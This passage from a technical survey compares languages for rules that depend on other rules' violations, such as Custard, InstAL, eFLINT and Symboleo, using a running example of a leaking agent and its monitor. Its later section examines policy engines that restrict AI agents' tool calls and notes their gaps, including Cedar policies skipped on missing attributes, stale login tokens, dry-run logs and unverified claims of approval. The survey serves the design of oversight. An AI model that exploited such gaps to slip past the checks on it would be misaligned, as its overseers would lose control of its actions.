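1. It checks the condition of the rule. If this is true, the program adds an expectation, labelled with the current state.
2. It compares each expectation with the history so far. If the history already makes the expectation true, it is fulfilled. If the history already makes it false, it is violated.
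3. It rewrites every undecided expectation from the viewpoint of the next state. After an hour without a report, "report within 24 hours" becomes "report within 23 hours".

The second step ignores later states even when the program has them, as in an audit of an old log. Suppose A leaked a record at hour 0 and M reported it at hour 20. A program that used the later states could count M's duty as fulfilled at hour 0. S's eight hours to answer would then start at hour 0 and run out before the report arrived.

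In one of the paper's tests, a customer who has placed an order must not place another until paying for the first. The program gives these results for four states:

| State | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First order | An expectation begins. |
| 2 | Second order | The expectation from state 1 is violated, and another begins. |
| 3 | Payment | The expectation from state 2 is fulfilled. |
| 4 | Third order | A new expectation begins. |

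The labels keep the two expectations apart, so the payment in state 3 doesn't cancel the violation in state 2.

Before 2011, a rule couldn't depend on whether another rule's expectations had been fulfilled or violated. Cranefield and colleagues removed this restriction that year, explaining that it had never been necessary. Exp, Fulf and Viol depend only on the present and the past, so the program can decide immediately whether they are true, wherever they appear. In a test of the extended program, one rule required an event q at some point after an event p, and a second rule required the first to be fulfilled before state 3. When p occurred in state 1 and q in state 3, the program found that the first rule was fulfilled in state 3 and the second was never fulfilled.

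### Custard

Chopra and Singh's language Custard combines names for norms with deadlines, variables and counting. Its four types of norm are commitments, prohibitions, authorizations and powers. Commitments and prohibitions are roughly the obligations and prohibitions of other languages. An authorization gives an agent access to something, and a power lets an agent change other norms by declaring the change, as when a patient fills in a form to give a health coach access to records.

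Each norm names two agents and has up to three clauses. The "create" clause describes the event that creates an instance of the norm, and the "detach" clause describes the event that brings that instance into force. "Detach" can be left out if the norm has no further condition. The last clause is "discharge", which describes the event that fulfils the norm. Prohibitions have a "violate" clause instead.

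The part of the grammar that matters for nesting looks like this, in simplified form:

```
norm        =  type(agent, agent, expression, expression, expression)
expression  =  event[start, end]
            |  expression where test
            |  expression and / or / except expression
event       =  recorded event  |  life event  |  aggregate
life event  =  created norm  |  detached norm  |  discharged norm
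            |  expired norm  |  violated norm
```

The grammar is recursive because a norm contains expressions, an expression contains events, and an event can be something that happens to another norm, such as its violation. So an author can put "violated R1" in any clause of any norm, with no limit on the depth of nesting. An aggregate is a calculation over events, such as a count or a sum, with a threshold.

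An instance is created when its create event occurs. It is detached when the detach event has occurred too, and it expires if the detach event fails to occur in the time allowed. The other two life events depend on the type of norm:

| Type | Discharged | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The discharge event occurred, along with the create or detach event. | The create and detach events occurred, but the discharge event did not. |
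| Prohibition | The create and detach events occurred, but the violate event did not. | All three events occurred. |
| Authorization | All three events occurred. | Never |
| Power | All three events occurred. | Never |

"Did not" means that the event failed to occur within its interval, and Custard dates this failure to the end of the interval. M therefore violates R2 at hour 24, even if nobody notices the missing report until later.

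The "never" for authorizations reflects Custard's assumption that access controls always work. A company that doubts its controls should write the access as a commitment, so that other rules can respond when somebody blocks that access. Chopra and Singh say their approach could accommodate other definitions.

#### Three violations in a year

The main example concerns a company that stores patients' health data, here called the provider. It links several norms:

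1. The provider sends login details to a third party, such as a health coach. This creates an authorization for the coach to obtain a patient's data between one and ten days after requesting it.
2. When the coach obtains the data, the authorization is discharged. This creates a prohibition on forwarding the data to anyone else.
3. Each time the coach forwards the data, it violates the prohibition.
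4. If there are more than two violations within 365 days, the provider must declare the coach "out of compliance" within 10 days.

The prohibition depends on a fulfilment, and the provider's commitment depends on violations of the prohibition, so the example nests both kinds of event. In simplified notation, with new names, the commitment is:

```
commitment Declare: provider to patient
create     SignedUp
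detach     count of violated NoForwarding, for each disclosure, > 2
           [SignedUp, SignedUp + 365]
discharge  Sanction [, detached Declare + 10]
```

Suppose the patient signs up on day 0 and the coach forwards data on days 40, 90 and 200. The provider's 10 days start on day 365, not day 200, because Custard dates every aggregate to the end of its period so that later events can't change the result. This makes sense for a sum that could fall again. But a count of violations can only rise, so waiting has no benefit here and allows the provider to do nothing for 165 days. The provider may still act on day 200, because the period for the declaration has an end but no start.

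The period also starts at a different time in the code than in the accompanying description, which refers to the year after the patient authorizes the coach. The code counts from the day the patient signed up with the provider. If the patient signs up on day 0 and authorizes the coach on day 300, the code covers only the coach's first 65 days.

The count is separate for each disclosure, which is a permission that a patient gives to a third party, so three coaches who each forward data once won't reach the threshold together. But if a patient withdraws a coach's permission and later grants a new one, the coach's count restarts at zero. An author who wants a single count for each coach has to group the violations by coach instead.

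#### R1 to R4 in Custard

With one hour as the unit of time, the company's rules become:

```
prohibition R1: A by company
create     Deployed
violate    Leaked

commitment R2: M to S
create     violated R1
discharge  Reported [, violated R1 + 24]

commitment R3: S to company
create     violated R2
discharge  Suspended [, violated R2 + 2]

commitment R4: S to M
create     discharged R2
discharge  Answered [, discharged R2 + 8]
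```

For the earlier hour-by-hour example, in which M reports the leak at hour 30, Custard gives the same results as the timeline, with R1, R2 and R3 violated and no instance of R4.

Custard requires the author to specify to whom each duty is owed, which the original four rules leave open. Here S owes the company the suspension and M an answer, so M may demand an explanation if S doesn't answer.

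The company also has to give each leak an identifying number and include it in the log's records of reports, suspensions and answers, so that Custard can match these events. If the record of a suspension lacks the number, nobody can tell which missed report it was for. S might then appear to have kept R3 because it suspended M last year over a different leak.

A rule about three leaks in 30 days is harder to express than the health-data example suggests, because the period has to start at a particular event, such as the first day of a month. If one period ends on day 30 and the next begins on day 31, the count never exceeds two when two leaks happen on day 29 and two on day 31. To catch them, the company would need overlapping periods, such as a new one starting each day.

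### Was Custard the first to do this?

Chopra and Singh's claim that nesting and aggregation "are not supported in any of the existing languages" is wrong if it refers to nesting on its own. Oren and colleagues had a norm with the condition violated(nm1) eight years earlier, and Cranefield and colleagues had allowed nesting to any depth since 2011. Cranefield and colleagues had also found two older logics of commitments, one by Verdicchio and Colombetti and one by Bentahar and others, that appeared to let a commitment refer to the fulfilment or violation of another.

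*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015), by the same two researchers, is another counterexample. It is a language for commitments that already had the five life events. In one of its examples, a merchant who violates a commitment to ship goods must refund 110% of the payment within nine days. The condition that triggers the refund is violated(DiscountQuote), where DiscountQuote is the name of the shipping commitment. The Custard paper describes Cupid as limited to commitments and lacking aggregation, but doesn't mention that it had nesting.

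| Work | How a rule refers to another's violation | Means of counting violations |
|---|---|---|
| López y López and colleagues | By restating the goals that an agent failed to achieve | None |
| Oren and colleagues | By the norm's name | No operator |
| Cranefield and colleagues | By including the whole rule | No operator |
| Chopra and Singh, Cupid | By the norm's name | Left to future work |
| Chopra and Singh, Custard | By the norm's name | Count, sum, minimum, maximum and average |

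The claim about aggregation is true relative to these earlier works, since none of them has an aggregation operator. Custard also appears to be the first of the works compared here to combine nesting and aggregation. It extends Cupid's nesting from commitments to prohibitions, authorizations and powers.

A rule about the number of violations does not always need a counting operator, though. In the logic of Oren and colleagues, an author can write "there are three different instances of R1 that A has violated". Cranefield and colleagues have operators for the past, so an author can write "there is a violation now, there was one earlier, and there was another before that". Both methods work for a threshold of three but become unwieldy for a threshold of fifty, and neither helps with sums. In Custard, an author could directly write a rule that S must act once A's leaks contain more than 1,000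 customer records in total, while the older languages would need another program to add them up.

Custard may still appear under its older name, Cupid. *Norms and Organizations* (Singh, 2025), a set of university course slides, presents the health-data norms as examples of Cupid. The slides also show why authors need such a language. Software translates each norm into database queries, and the query that finds violations of the merchant's commitment is 413 lines long.

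## Institutional and legal languages that record violations as facts

Van Binsbergen, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *eFLINT* that raising an arm is usually a request to ask a question in a classroom but a bid at an auction. Languages for institutions, contracts and statutes record both the event and its meaning under the rules. They treat a violation, like a bid or a debt, as a fact about what events mean under the rules.

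This section covers five languages that record violations. Rules can depend on a recorded violation in InstAL, eFLINT, Symboleo and LegalRuleML, but not in T-NORM.

### InstAL

InstAL describes an institution, a set of rules that governs a group of agents, in terms of events and fluents. An event happens at a moment, whereas a fluent is a fact that stays true until an event ends it. Norms are fluents. *A Framework for Institutions Governing Institutions* (King, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of InstAL in which obl(x, d) means that x must happen before d, and pro(x, d) means that x must not happen before d.

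If the deadline of an obligation arrives first, the program produces the event viol(obl(x, d)). If x comes first, it produces disch(obl(x, d)), where "disch" stands for "discharged". A consequence rule, which determines the fluents that an event starts or ends, can respond to these events like any others. R1 to R4 therefore need one consequence rule each:

```
⟨∅, deployed(a)⟩
    → { pro(leak(a,R), end) }
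⟨∅, viol(pro(leak(a,R), end))⟩
    → { obl(report(m,s,R), due2(R)) }
⟨∅, viol(obl(report(m,s,R), due2(R)))⟩
    → { obl(suspend(s,m,R), due3(R)) }
⟨∅, disch(obl(report(m,s,R), due2(R)))⟩
    → { obl(answer(s,m,R), due4(R)) }
```

The symbol ∅ means that the rule has no condition besides the event. R stands for any record, and a clock has to produce due2(R) 24 hours after the leak. The fourth rule depends on discharge events, which King and colleagues added to the InstAL framework.

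A norm ends as soon as an agent violates it. This suits R2, since a report at hour 30 can't undo a violation at hour 24. It suits R1 less well, because the first leak of a record ends the ban on leaking it, so leaking it again would break no rule. An author might add a rule that restarts the ban after each violation, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this works. In its formal description, the next state contains no norm that an agent has just violated, but the accompanying program keeps such a norm if a rule restarts it at the same moment. Giving each outgoing message its own number and banning each one separately avoids the problem.

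A violation is only an event, so by default it leaves no lasting record. To express a rule such as "A may search the whole database until A violates R1", a rule writer can have the violation start an ordinary fluent, such as has_leaked(a), and test for that fluent.

### Norms for an institution

King and colleagues extended InstAL so that one institution can govern another. In their framework, a first-tier institution imposes norms on agents, a second-tier institution imposes norms on the first, and further tiers are possible. EU directives similarly govern the legislation of member states.

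Their example is a contract for photographing weather damage. When the client requests a photograph, the photographer must provide one before leaving the area. The photographer also has a policy about which contracts are acceptable. A contract may impose a duty to fulfil a request only after the photographer has accepted that request, and it must not oblige the photographer to reveal a sensitive location.

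In a test run, the client requests a photograph, and the photographer leaves without accepting the request or providing a picture. This produces one violation in each tier. The photographer violates the contract by leaving, and the contract violates the policy by imposing the duty too early. The photographer is now in a sensitive street, and the client asks for the photographer's location. The contract imposes a duty to reveal it, which violates the policy again, although this time the photographer has not yet disobeyed anything.

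R3 responds to M's conduct, but the policy applies to what the contract requires, so a violation of the policy shows that the contract needs changing. King and colleagues pass these violations to a program that searches for the smallest amendments that would remove them. One amendment it finds is to impose the duty to reveal a location only if the location is not sensitive.

A second-tier norm can mention a violation too. King and colleagues suggest one under which an institution may oblige someone to pay a fine only after an agent has violated a norm. With a similar norm, the company could detect a badly written R3 that ordered S to suspend M before M had missed a deadline. But the company would still need R3, because the second-tier norm doesn't require S to do anything when M stays silent.

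### T-NORM

T-NORM, the model that Fornara and colleagues used for the Milan traffic charge, has two stores of data. The State Knowledge Base contains events, such as a car entering the restricted area, and the Deontic Knowledge Base contains the resulting duties, along with their fulfilments and violations. A norm's conditions refer to the first store and its results go into the second, so a violation can't trigger a norm even though the program has recorded it.

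An author has to start R2 from the leak instead. In slightly simplified notation:

```
NORM R2
ON ?e1 WHERE SendOut(?e1) AND actor(?e1, A)
THEN
   COMPUTE ?due = time of ?e1 + 24 hours
   CREATE  DeonticRelation(?dr)
   ON ?e2 BEFORE ?due
      WHERE Report(?e2) AND actor(?e2, M) AND reason(?e2, ?e1)
   THEN ASSERT fulfills(M, ?dr)
   ELSE ASSERT violates(M, ?dr)
```

Somebody has to update this version of R2 when R1 changes, as with any version that mentions only the event. T-NORM makes the update easier to forget, because an author can change the effect of R1 by adding an exception, without touching R1's text. Exceptions are separate statements that stop a norm from producing a duty, a fulfilment or a violation. In one example, school teachers may borrow DVDs that libraries can't yet lend to anyone else. Fornara and colleagues keep exceptions outside the norms so that nobody has to edit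 a norm while agents are reasoning about it. If the company added an exception to R1 for auditors, R2 would still cover transfers to them.

Exceptions have some access to the second store. One type applies only if nobody has yet fulfilled or violated the duty. For example, someone who tests positive for Covid-19 must stay at home for 15 days, but may leave if the house catches fire.

The software underneath T-NORM could support the original R2. It turns each norm into three production rules, which are if-then rules that a program applies to a set of facts, and these can use both stores. T-NORM also links each violation to the event that caused it. An author who worked directly with production rules could therefore replace the condition about sending a record with this one:

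```
violated(?dr1, ?e1) AND isGenerated(?dr1, R1)
```

R2 would then apply to any event that violated R1, and an exception to R1 for auditors would automatically carry over to R2. For R3, the event would be the passing of M's deadline.

Fornara and colleagues argue that the order in which the program applies norms of equal priority can't affect the final result, partly because norms change only the Deontic Knowledge Base. That argument no longer suffices once norms can also depend on the contents of the Deontic Knowledge Base. For instance, a rule that applies when there is no violation could take effect just before another rule records one.

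Fornara and colleagues leave sanctions and rewards to future work. They also point to an earlier model, by Álvarez-Napagao and others, in which violating one norm does activate another.

### eFLINT

eFLINT is a language for turning laws, contracts and organisational policies into programs that check whether people and software comply. Its name is short for "executable FLINT", after a notation for legal experts. An author declares types of facts, acts, events and duties. Each duty has a holder, who must perform it, and a claimant, to whom the holder owes it. It can also have conditions that determine when it is violated.

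Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *A Stable Model Semantics for eFLINT Norm Specifications and Model Checking Scenarios*, give an example that closely resembles R2. Anyone who accesses a dataset must notify the people who control it within ten time steps. Following that example, R2 and R3 could look like this:

```
Duty must-report
  Holder monitor  Claimant supervisor
  Related to record, deadline
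  Violated when elapsed(deadline)

Duty must-suspend
  Holder supervisor  Claimant company
  Related to must-report
  Holds when Violated(must-report)
             && Not(suspended(must-report))
  Violated when elapsed(must-report.deadline + 2)
```

The "Holds when" clause makes R3 depend on the violation of R2. It can do so because it accepts any expression that is true or false, including Violated(...). *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language eFLINT* (van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller, 2025) describes the current version of the language, in which Violated(...) can also be used in the conditions for an act or in another duty's violation condition.

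#### When the violation ends

Violated(must-report) is true only while M's duty exists. Reporting, even late, ends the duty and therefore the violation. If M reported at hour 25, S's duty to suspend M would disappear an hour before it was due.

If the company wants S to suspend M anyway, the author can replace the "Holds when" clause with an event that creates the duty:

```
Event report-overdue
  Related to must-report, supervisor, company
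  Creates must-suspend() When Violated(must-report)
```

A timer triggers this event once the deadline passes. A duty created this way lasts until an act or event ends it, so M's late report no longer affects S.

#### Prohibited acts and fulfilments

In eFLINT, a prohibited act is a violation at the moment somebody performs it, whereas a violated duty is a continuing state. Violated(...) works for duties but not for prohibited acts, so an author can't use it for R1.

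There is another way to link R2 to R1. Since version 3 of the language, an act has its effects even if it is prohibited. Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain that authors can add "When Enabled(...)" to limit an effect to permitted acts. Reversing this test limits the effect to prohibited ones:

```
Act send-out
  Actor agent
  Related to record, recipient, instant
  Holds when agent
  Conditioned by auditor(recipient)
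  Creates must-report(monitor, supervisor, record, instant + 24)
    When Not(Enabled(send-out()))
```

Here, R1 allows A to send records only to auditors. If A sends one to anyone else, M has 24 hours to report it. If the company later changes the "Conditioned by" clause, M's duty will change too. The drawback is that the consequence is part of the act's declaration, as in the languages that have a fixed place for consequences.

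R4 takes more work because eFLINT has no operator for fulfilment. The end of a duty isn't enough, since the company could also release M from it. The author can instead attach S's duty to the act of reporting:

```
Act report
  Actor monitor  Recipient supervisor
  Related to must-report
  Holds when must-report
  Terminates must-report
  Creates must-answer(supervisor, monitor, must-report)
    When Holds(must-report) && Not(Violated(must-report))
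```

In the last line, the first test excludes a report that M had no duty to make, and the second excludes a late one. Both tests apply to the situation just before the report, so it doesn't matter that the report also ends the duty.

#### Who decides that time is up

In the code above, M violates its duty when a clock records that the deadline has passed. But a violation condition can also be a fact that somebody has to assert. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". In their 2020 paper, van Binsbergen and colleagues use a separate event to establish that the delay has become undue, instead of trying to calculate it. The duty to correct the data is violated after that event.

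They also describe a claimant who starts a timer and announces when the holder should have finished. In one version, a teacher announces that a child's homework is due. For R2 the claimant is S, who could avoid R3 by staying silent, so a clock that S doesn't control would be safer.

The same paper describes a program, called a normative actor, that keeps track of an eFLINT specification and tells a duty's holder and claimant when the duty is violated. The claimant might then have the power to notify an authority, which might have the power to impose a penalty. This resembles R2 and R3, except that whoever has a power can choose not to use it. To hold M and S responsible for failing to act, the company has to give them duties.

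#### eFLINT in use

eFLINT has moved beyond research prototypes. In October 2025, a Dutch platform for exchanging data about mobility and cities went into service with a component that uses eFLINT to enforce its governance rules and parts of the GDPR. By April 2026, its specification had 1,543 lines of code.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues tested two interpreters, programs that run eFLINT code, on this specification. On the most complex of four test scenarios, which had 49 statements, the original interpreter took about 19.5 seconds and a newer one took 3.7. The newer interpreter also gives conditions containing "Not" a well-defined meaning, which matters for R4. However, it needs the whole sequence of events before it starts, whereas the original can process events as they arrive. To monitor events live with the newer interpreter, a company would have to rerun it on the longer log after each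 event.

### Symboleo

Symboleo is a language for legal contracts, which consist of obligations and powers. Each of these can have a trigger, such as the violation of another obligation. In the language's usual example, a contract for the sale of meat, the seller gains the power to suspend delivery if the buyer doesn't pay on time.

R3 has the same structure, with an obligation in place of the power. With the deadline in plain words, it looks like this:

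```
R3: Happens(Violated(obligations.R2))
      -> Obligation(S, company, true,
                    S suspends M within 2 hours)
```

S is the debtor, who must act, and the company is the creditor. The word "true" means the obligation has no further condition. For R4, the author would replace Violated with Fulfilled and oblige S to answer M.

Symboleo and eFLINT draw on the event calculus, a logic for working out which facts are true after a series of events. Van Binsbergen and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper that eFLINT evaluates expressions in the current situation, while Symboleo's expressions concern the whole timeline. A Symboleo trigger can therefore refer to the moment M missed its deadline. If M reports at hour 25, it still violated R2 at hour 24, and S still has to suspend it.

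### LegalRuleML

OASIS, a technical standards organisation, publishes LegalRuleML, an XML format for exchanging legal rules between programs. Fornara and colleagues name LegalRuleML and ODRL as the two current standards for writing norms.

The format has an element for the violation of a norm and another, called Compliance, for its fulfilment. Either can appear in the condition of a rule. Without the technical prefixes, and with plain words for the duty, R3 looks like this:

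```
<PrescriptiveStatement key="R3">
  <Rule>
    <if>
      <Violation keyref="#M-must-report"/>
    </if>
    <then>
      <Obligation>
        S suspends M within 2 hours
      </Obligation>
    </then>
  </Rule>
</PrescriptiveStatement>
```

The "keyref" attribute links the violation to the duty in R2. If the company changes M's deadline there, R3 needs no edit.

LegalRuleML also has separate elements for penalties and reparations. A penalty statement contains the sanction or corrective duty, and a reparation statement links the penalty to the rule it enforces. Several rules can therefore share one penalty, and an author can change the penalty without editing the rules. Another element holds an ordered list of duties, where each duty after the first applies if the bound party violates the one before, much like the chains of Governatori and Rotolo.

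Like ODRL's remedies, these elements suit duties that make up for a breach, so R2 and R3 are better written as ordinary rules like the one above.

LegalRuleML is an interchange format, so it defines what its elements stand for but leaves the reasoning to the programs that use them. It has no procedure for calculating when M has violated R2 or whether a late report ends the violation. Two programs can therefore read the same file correctly and reach different conclusions. If M reports at hour 25, S has to suspend M according to a program that treats violations as permanent, but not according to one that lets a late report end them.

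A company that exchanges rules in this format should therefore send worked cases with the file. The leak with a report at hour 30 would be a good one, with the expected status of R1 to R4 at each hour. A version with the report at hour 25 would reveal the disagreement just described.

### Choosing among the five languages

Expressing R3 depends mainly on whether a language allows a violation to be a condition. InstAL, eFLINT, Symboleo and LegalRuleML do, while in T-NORM an author has to describe the missed deadline or work outside the model. InstAL and Symboleo are the simplest choices for a company that wants S to act even after a late report. eFLINT suits a company that wants a late report to cancel the suspension, though it can also support the stricter policy through an event. With LegalRuleML, the company has to ask the program's supplier how the program treats a late report.

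R4's condition is a fulfilment, and Symboleo and the extended InstAL have the clearest notation for this. In eFLINT, the rule writer has to reconstruct fulfilment from the act and the state of the duty. T-NORM records fulfilments, but its norms can't use them. LegalRuleML's Compliance element works for R4, but a program might treat A as complying with R1 on every day without a leak, which would be too early for a quarterly reward.

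None of the five languages has a simple, ready-made way to write "if A violates any rule, M must report it". In Symboleo and LegalRuleML, an author usually refers to a violation by naming a particular norm, and so would have to list A's twenty rules. eFLINT has "for all" and "there exists", but each applies to a single declared type, so one condition can cover every overdue report but not every kind of duty.

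In eFLINT, an author can reduce the work by declaring a general fact called "breach" and deriving it from each type of duty. M's duty then depends only on that fact. Van Binsbergen and colleagues designed the language to let authors extend a type without rewriting it, so a twenty-first duty would need one more short clause, which somebody would still have to remember to add. Alternatively, the author could declare one general type of duty, with the required task as a field. A single condition would then cover every present or future duty, though prohibited acts would still need separate treatment.

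The programs that run InstAL and T-NORM come closer to a general rule. King and colleagues translate institutions into a logic program, and one of its rules contains occurred(viol(N), ...), where N can be any norm. They use this expression to find runs in which an institution violates a norm from the tier above, but an author could also use it to create a duty for M. In T-NORM's second store, violates(A, ?dr) matches A's violation of any duty or prohibition.

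The T-NORM expression has the advantage of naming the violator. InstAL's viol(N) identifies the norm, but norms in King and colleagues' version have no separate place for the agent they bind. A rule covering every N would therefore include M's own duty to report. If M missed a deadline, it would have to report that failure too, and missing the new deadline would create yet another duty to report. To prevent this, the rule's author would need to list the norms that bind A and keep the list up to date.

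## Policy languages for AI agents, and rewriting rules that they cannot nest

The policy languages that companies now use to restrict AI agents mostly come from access control, the part of computer security that decides who may open which file. An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as send an email or search a database. A policy engine checks each proposed call against the company's rules and allows or blocks it.

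This suits R1, because the engine can block A's email before a record leaves the company. It suits R2 badly, because an engine that can only allow or block cannot give M a task. The engine also runs only when an agent proposes a call, so it has nothing to check if M stays silent after a leak.

These engines can still take past violations into account if the information reaches them along with the call.

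### Cedar and Rego

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Cedar's documentation, each request includes a principal (who is acting), an action, a resource (what the action affects) and a context with further details. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a permit policy lets an agent process a refund if the user is John and the amount is below $500.

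*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as "stateless by design", so it remembers nothing from one request to the next. However, companies often use it with an entity store, a database of facts about principals and resources. Another program could count A's leaks and save the number there. Cedar's *Don’t use the context field to hold information about the principal* recommends attaching such facts to the principal. A single policy can then withdraw a permission after a violation:

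```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"A",
  action == Action::"searchAll",
  resource
)
when { principal.leaks > 0 };
```

Cedar doesn't determine whether A violated R1. The program that counts the leaks has to do that.

The policy also fails if A's entry in the database has no "leaks" attribute, because the condition then produces an error and Cedar skips any policy that produces one. A could then keep searching under another permit policy. It is safer to put the test in the permit policy, as `principal.leaks == 0`, because a skipped permit policy grants nothing.

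The company could suspend M in the same way once a report is overdue, by forbidding every action except reporting. But this is regimentation, like the timer that cuts M off at hour 24, so it leaves S without a duty.

AWS released Cedar policies for AgentCore, its service for running agents, in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, these policies can use only the tool's input and the caller's identity. Policy writers can't add custom attributes to a user, but they can read tags that come from the user's login token. That token could record a past leak as a role, such as "restricted". However, a token issued at 9 a.m. can't include a leak that happens at 10 a.m., so A would keep its old permissions until it got a new token.

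Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent, is less restrictive. A Rego query can return any data, and its rules can read whatever data the company supplies with the request. If this includes a list of violations, R3 is short:

```
must_suspend contains v.monitor if {
    some v in data.violations
    v.rule == "R2"
}
```

The query returns the monitors that S must suspend. Another program must supply the violations, run the query at the right time and notify S. The surrounding engine may not support such a list, however. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* accepts Rego and Cedar as add-ons, but its own rules can only allow, deny, audit or block.

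### Policies that read earlier events

*AgentSpec* (2025) introduces a language in which a rule has a triggering event, conditions and an enforcement step. For instance, if an agent starts a payment above a certain amount, the software asks the user to confirm it. As in N-2APL, the consequence has a fixed place in the rule, but the enforcement step usually responds to an attempt, before any breach. Typical enforcement steps, such as user confirmation or self-examination, affect the agent that triggered the rule, whereas R2 and R3 bind somebody else.

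*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentSpec and similar systems as testing individual tool calls, though some store information between calls and can check a limited history with enough custom code. Newer languages have built-in conditions about the past.

One of these is Dogwood, which *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes as a non-production interpreter that extends Cedar-derived policies with conditions on earlier events. *Tether* (2026) uses it to forbid an agent from uploading a file that was copied from a list of servers and not rewritten since. The plain Cedar policy in the same comparison just names the one file the agent may upload. AWS also documents "temporal policies" for AgentCore, so the limits described above may not apply to all of its policies.

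*LEANGUARD* (2026) describes policies that permit, require or forbid tool calls based on a journal of earlier events. When a rule requires a customer's consent, the customer must confirm on a trusted screen, because text in a tool's output doesn't count as evidence. A claim in an email that M has reported a leak would therefore not satisfy a rule that requires a report. The rules' conditions are ordinary definitions in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A policy author could define "A has violated R1" once and use it in many rules, but those rules would still only decide which calls may run.

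*Sapien* (2026) instead has the policy author describe the allowed sequences of tool calls. The engine permits a call only if the history, with that call added, could be the beginning of an allowed sequence. This is awkward after a breach. Suppose a leak gets into the history because somebody turned the engine off for an hour. No allowed sequence begins that way, so the engine would block every later call, including A's request that the recipient delete the record. The policy author could add "leak, then request deletion" as an allowed sequence, but the engine would then permit the leak.

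Most of these languages deal with one agent at a time, but R2 needs information about A to judge M. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, in which a decision about one agent's call can depend on what other agents did earlier. FORGE could block M's other work if A had leaked a record and M had not reported the leak. But FORGE acts only when an agent proposes an action.

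### Plain-language rules judged by a model

Google offers a service in which a language model applies rules written in ordinary English. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes it as still in preview in November 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the model receives the user's request, the rules, the available tools, the conversation so far and the proposed tool call, then returns ALLOW or DENY. Another check, on by default, denies calls that don't match what the user asked for.

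Because the model reads the conversation, a rule can depend on earlier events in it. In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. The model finds no approval in the conversation and denies the call. In a second version, the user says a named manager has approved the budget, and the call goes ahead. The only evidence of approval is the user's statement, which would not count as evidence in LEANGUARD.

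A policy author could write "Deny bulk searches if A has violated R1", and the model would apply the rule if the leak appeared in the conversation. A leak from last week's conversation probably wouldn't appear there. A Google engineer quoted by Help Net Security advises putting any facts that a policy needs into the agent's system instructions, the standing text it receives before a conversation. A program could keep a list of A's violations in those instructions.

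The engine replaces a blocked call with a message, so denials may also become part of the conversation. By default, the message identifies the rule the call broke. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* lets policy authors substitute their own wording, such as an apology to the user. A vague apology would leave the model without the reason when it evaluates later calls.

The model still cannot enforce R2. "M must report A's leaks within 24 hours" is a clear English sentence, but the model checks it only when an agent proposes a call, which may not happen at hour 24. The model could deny M's next call, but nobody would have told S to do anything.

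### When a denial is a violation

If an engine blocks A's email, A has only attempted to violate R1, because the record never left the company. A company that wants M to report such attempts needs a separate rule, such as one forbidding A from trying to send customer records outside. The engine's log can then show when A broke that rule, but similar entries can mean different things.

| Log entry | What happened to the call | What it means for R1 |
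|---|---|---|
| Cedar "Deny", with a forbid policy listed | Blocked because of a specific ban | An attempt, if the policy expresses R1 |
| Cedar "Deny", with no policy listed | Blocked because no permit policy applied | Perhaps nothing, since the call may have been harmless |
| Google "DENY", with enforcement on | Blocked because of a rule or the check against the user's request | Perhaps an attempt, depending on the reason |
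| Google "DENY", in dry run mode | Went ahead | A violation, if the reason is R1 and the model was right |

Dry run mode lets a company test its rules by recording verdicts without blocking anything. A denial in the log can therefore mean either a leak or a prevented leak, depending on whether enforcement was on. A program that applies R2 has to know which mode was in use. Because the check against the user's request can deny calls that break no rule, the program should also read the reason for each denial, or the company should turn that check off.

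Google doesn't list this log among the inputs to its model. AgentCore also records its decisions in an audit log, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, but the Cedar policies described above can't read that log. AgentCore lets a company run its own code before or after each tool call, and this code could check for past violations.

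### Penalties and the states of rules

Two recent research languages represent breaches more explicitly. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, attach penalties to prohibitions and obligations so that an agent can choose between plans that break rules. In their test, a simulated self-driving car responds to an emergency by driving into a "Do not enter" road and speeding on every stretch, which takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points. Without an emergency, the car chooses a plan that takes 67 units and incurs no penalty. They also suggest a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, for breaches that could harm people, and a separate rule that excludes any plan containing such a breach.

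For each breach, the software records the rule, the penalty and the time. This is close to the violation record that R3 needs, but the software uses it only to rank plans. A rule's condition can refer to what is permitted or obligatory, but not to an earlier penalty. The condition on a penalty can contain only facts that don't change, such as a speed limit, so the penalty can't rise for a repeat offender. The language could help M to weigh the penalty for not reporting, but it doesn't oblige S to respond.

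Yang, Wu and Ji (2026), in *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning*, do let rules depend on violations. They designed their format, MONIR, for checking products against technical standards. A rule's condition can test the state of any other rule by name, so R1 to R4 need little rewriting:

```
r1: true                 => F(leak)
r2: state(violated, r1)  => O(report_in_24h)
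r3: state(violated, r2)  => O(suspend_in_2h)
r4: state(fulfilled, r2) => O(answer_in_8h)
```

F means that something is forbidden, and O means that it is required. MONIR's core has no clock, so another program has to check whether M met the deadline. It also has no variables, so each leak needs its own copy of the rules.

MONIR can also represent missing and conflicting evidence. If there is no evidence about M's report, the state of r2 is "unknown", and neither r3 nor r4 applies, so some program must supply evidence at hour 24 that no report arrived. If M's log shows a report but the mail server's log shows that none arrived, r2 counts as both fulfilled and violated, and S must both suspend M and answer it. MONIR's standard report would mark this case as conflicted, so a person could investigate before S acts.

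Exceptions carry over from one rule to another. If another rule exempts transfers to auditors from r1, such a transfer doesn't violate r1, so r2 doesn't apply. A report by M doesn't cancel A's violation, although it would in a reparation chain.

An author can make M report a violation of any of A's twenty rules by writing one rule that lists all twenty and applies if at least one of them is violated. If A is given a twenty-first rule, somebody has to add it to the list, because MONIR has no variable that can stand for any rule.

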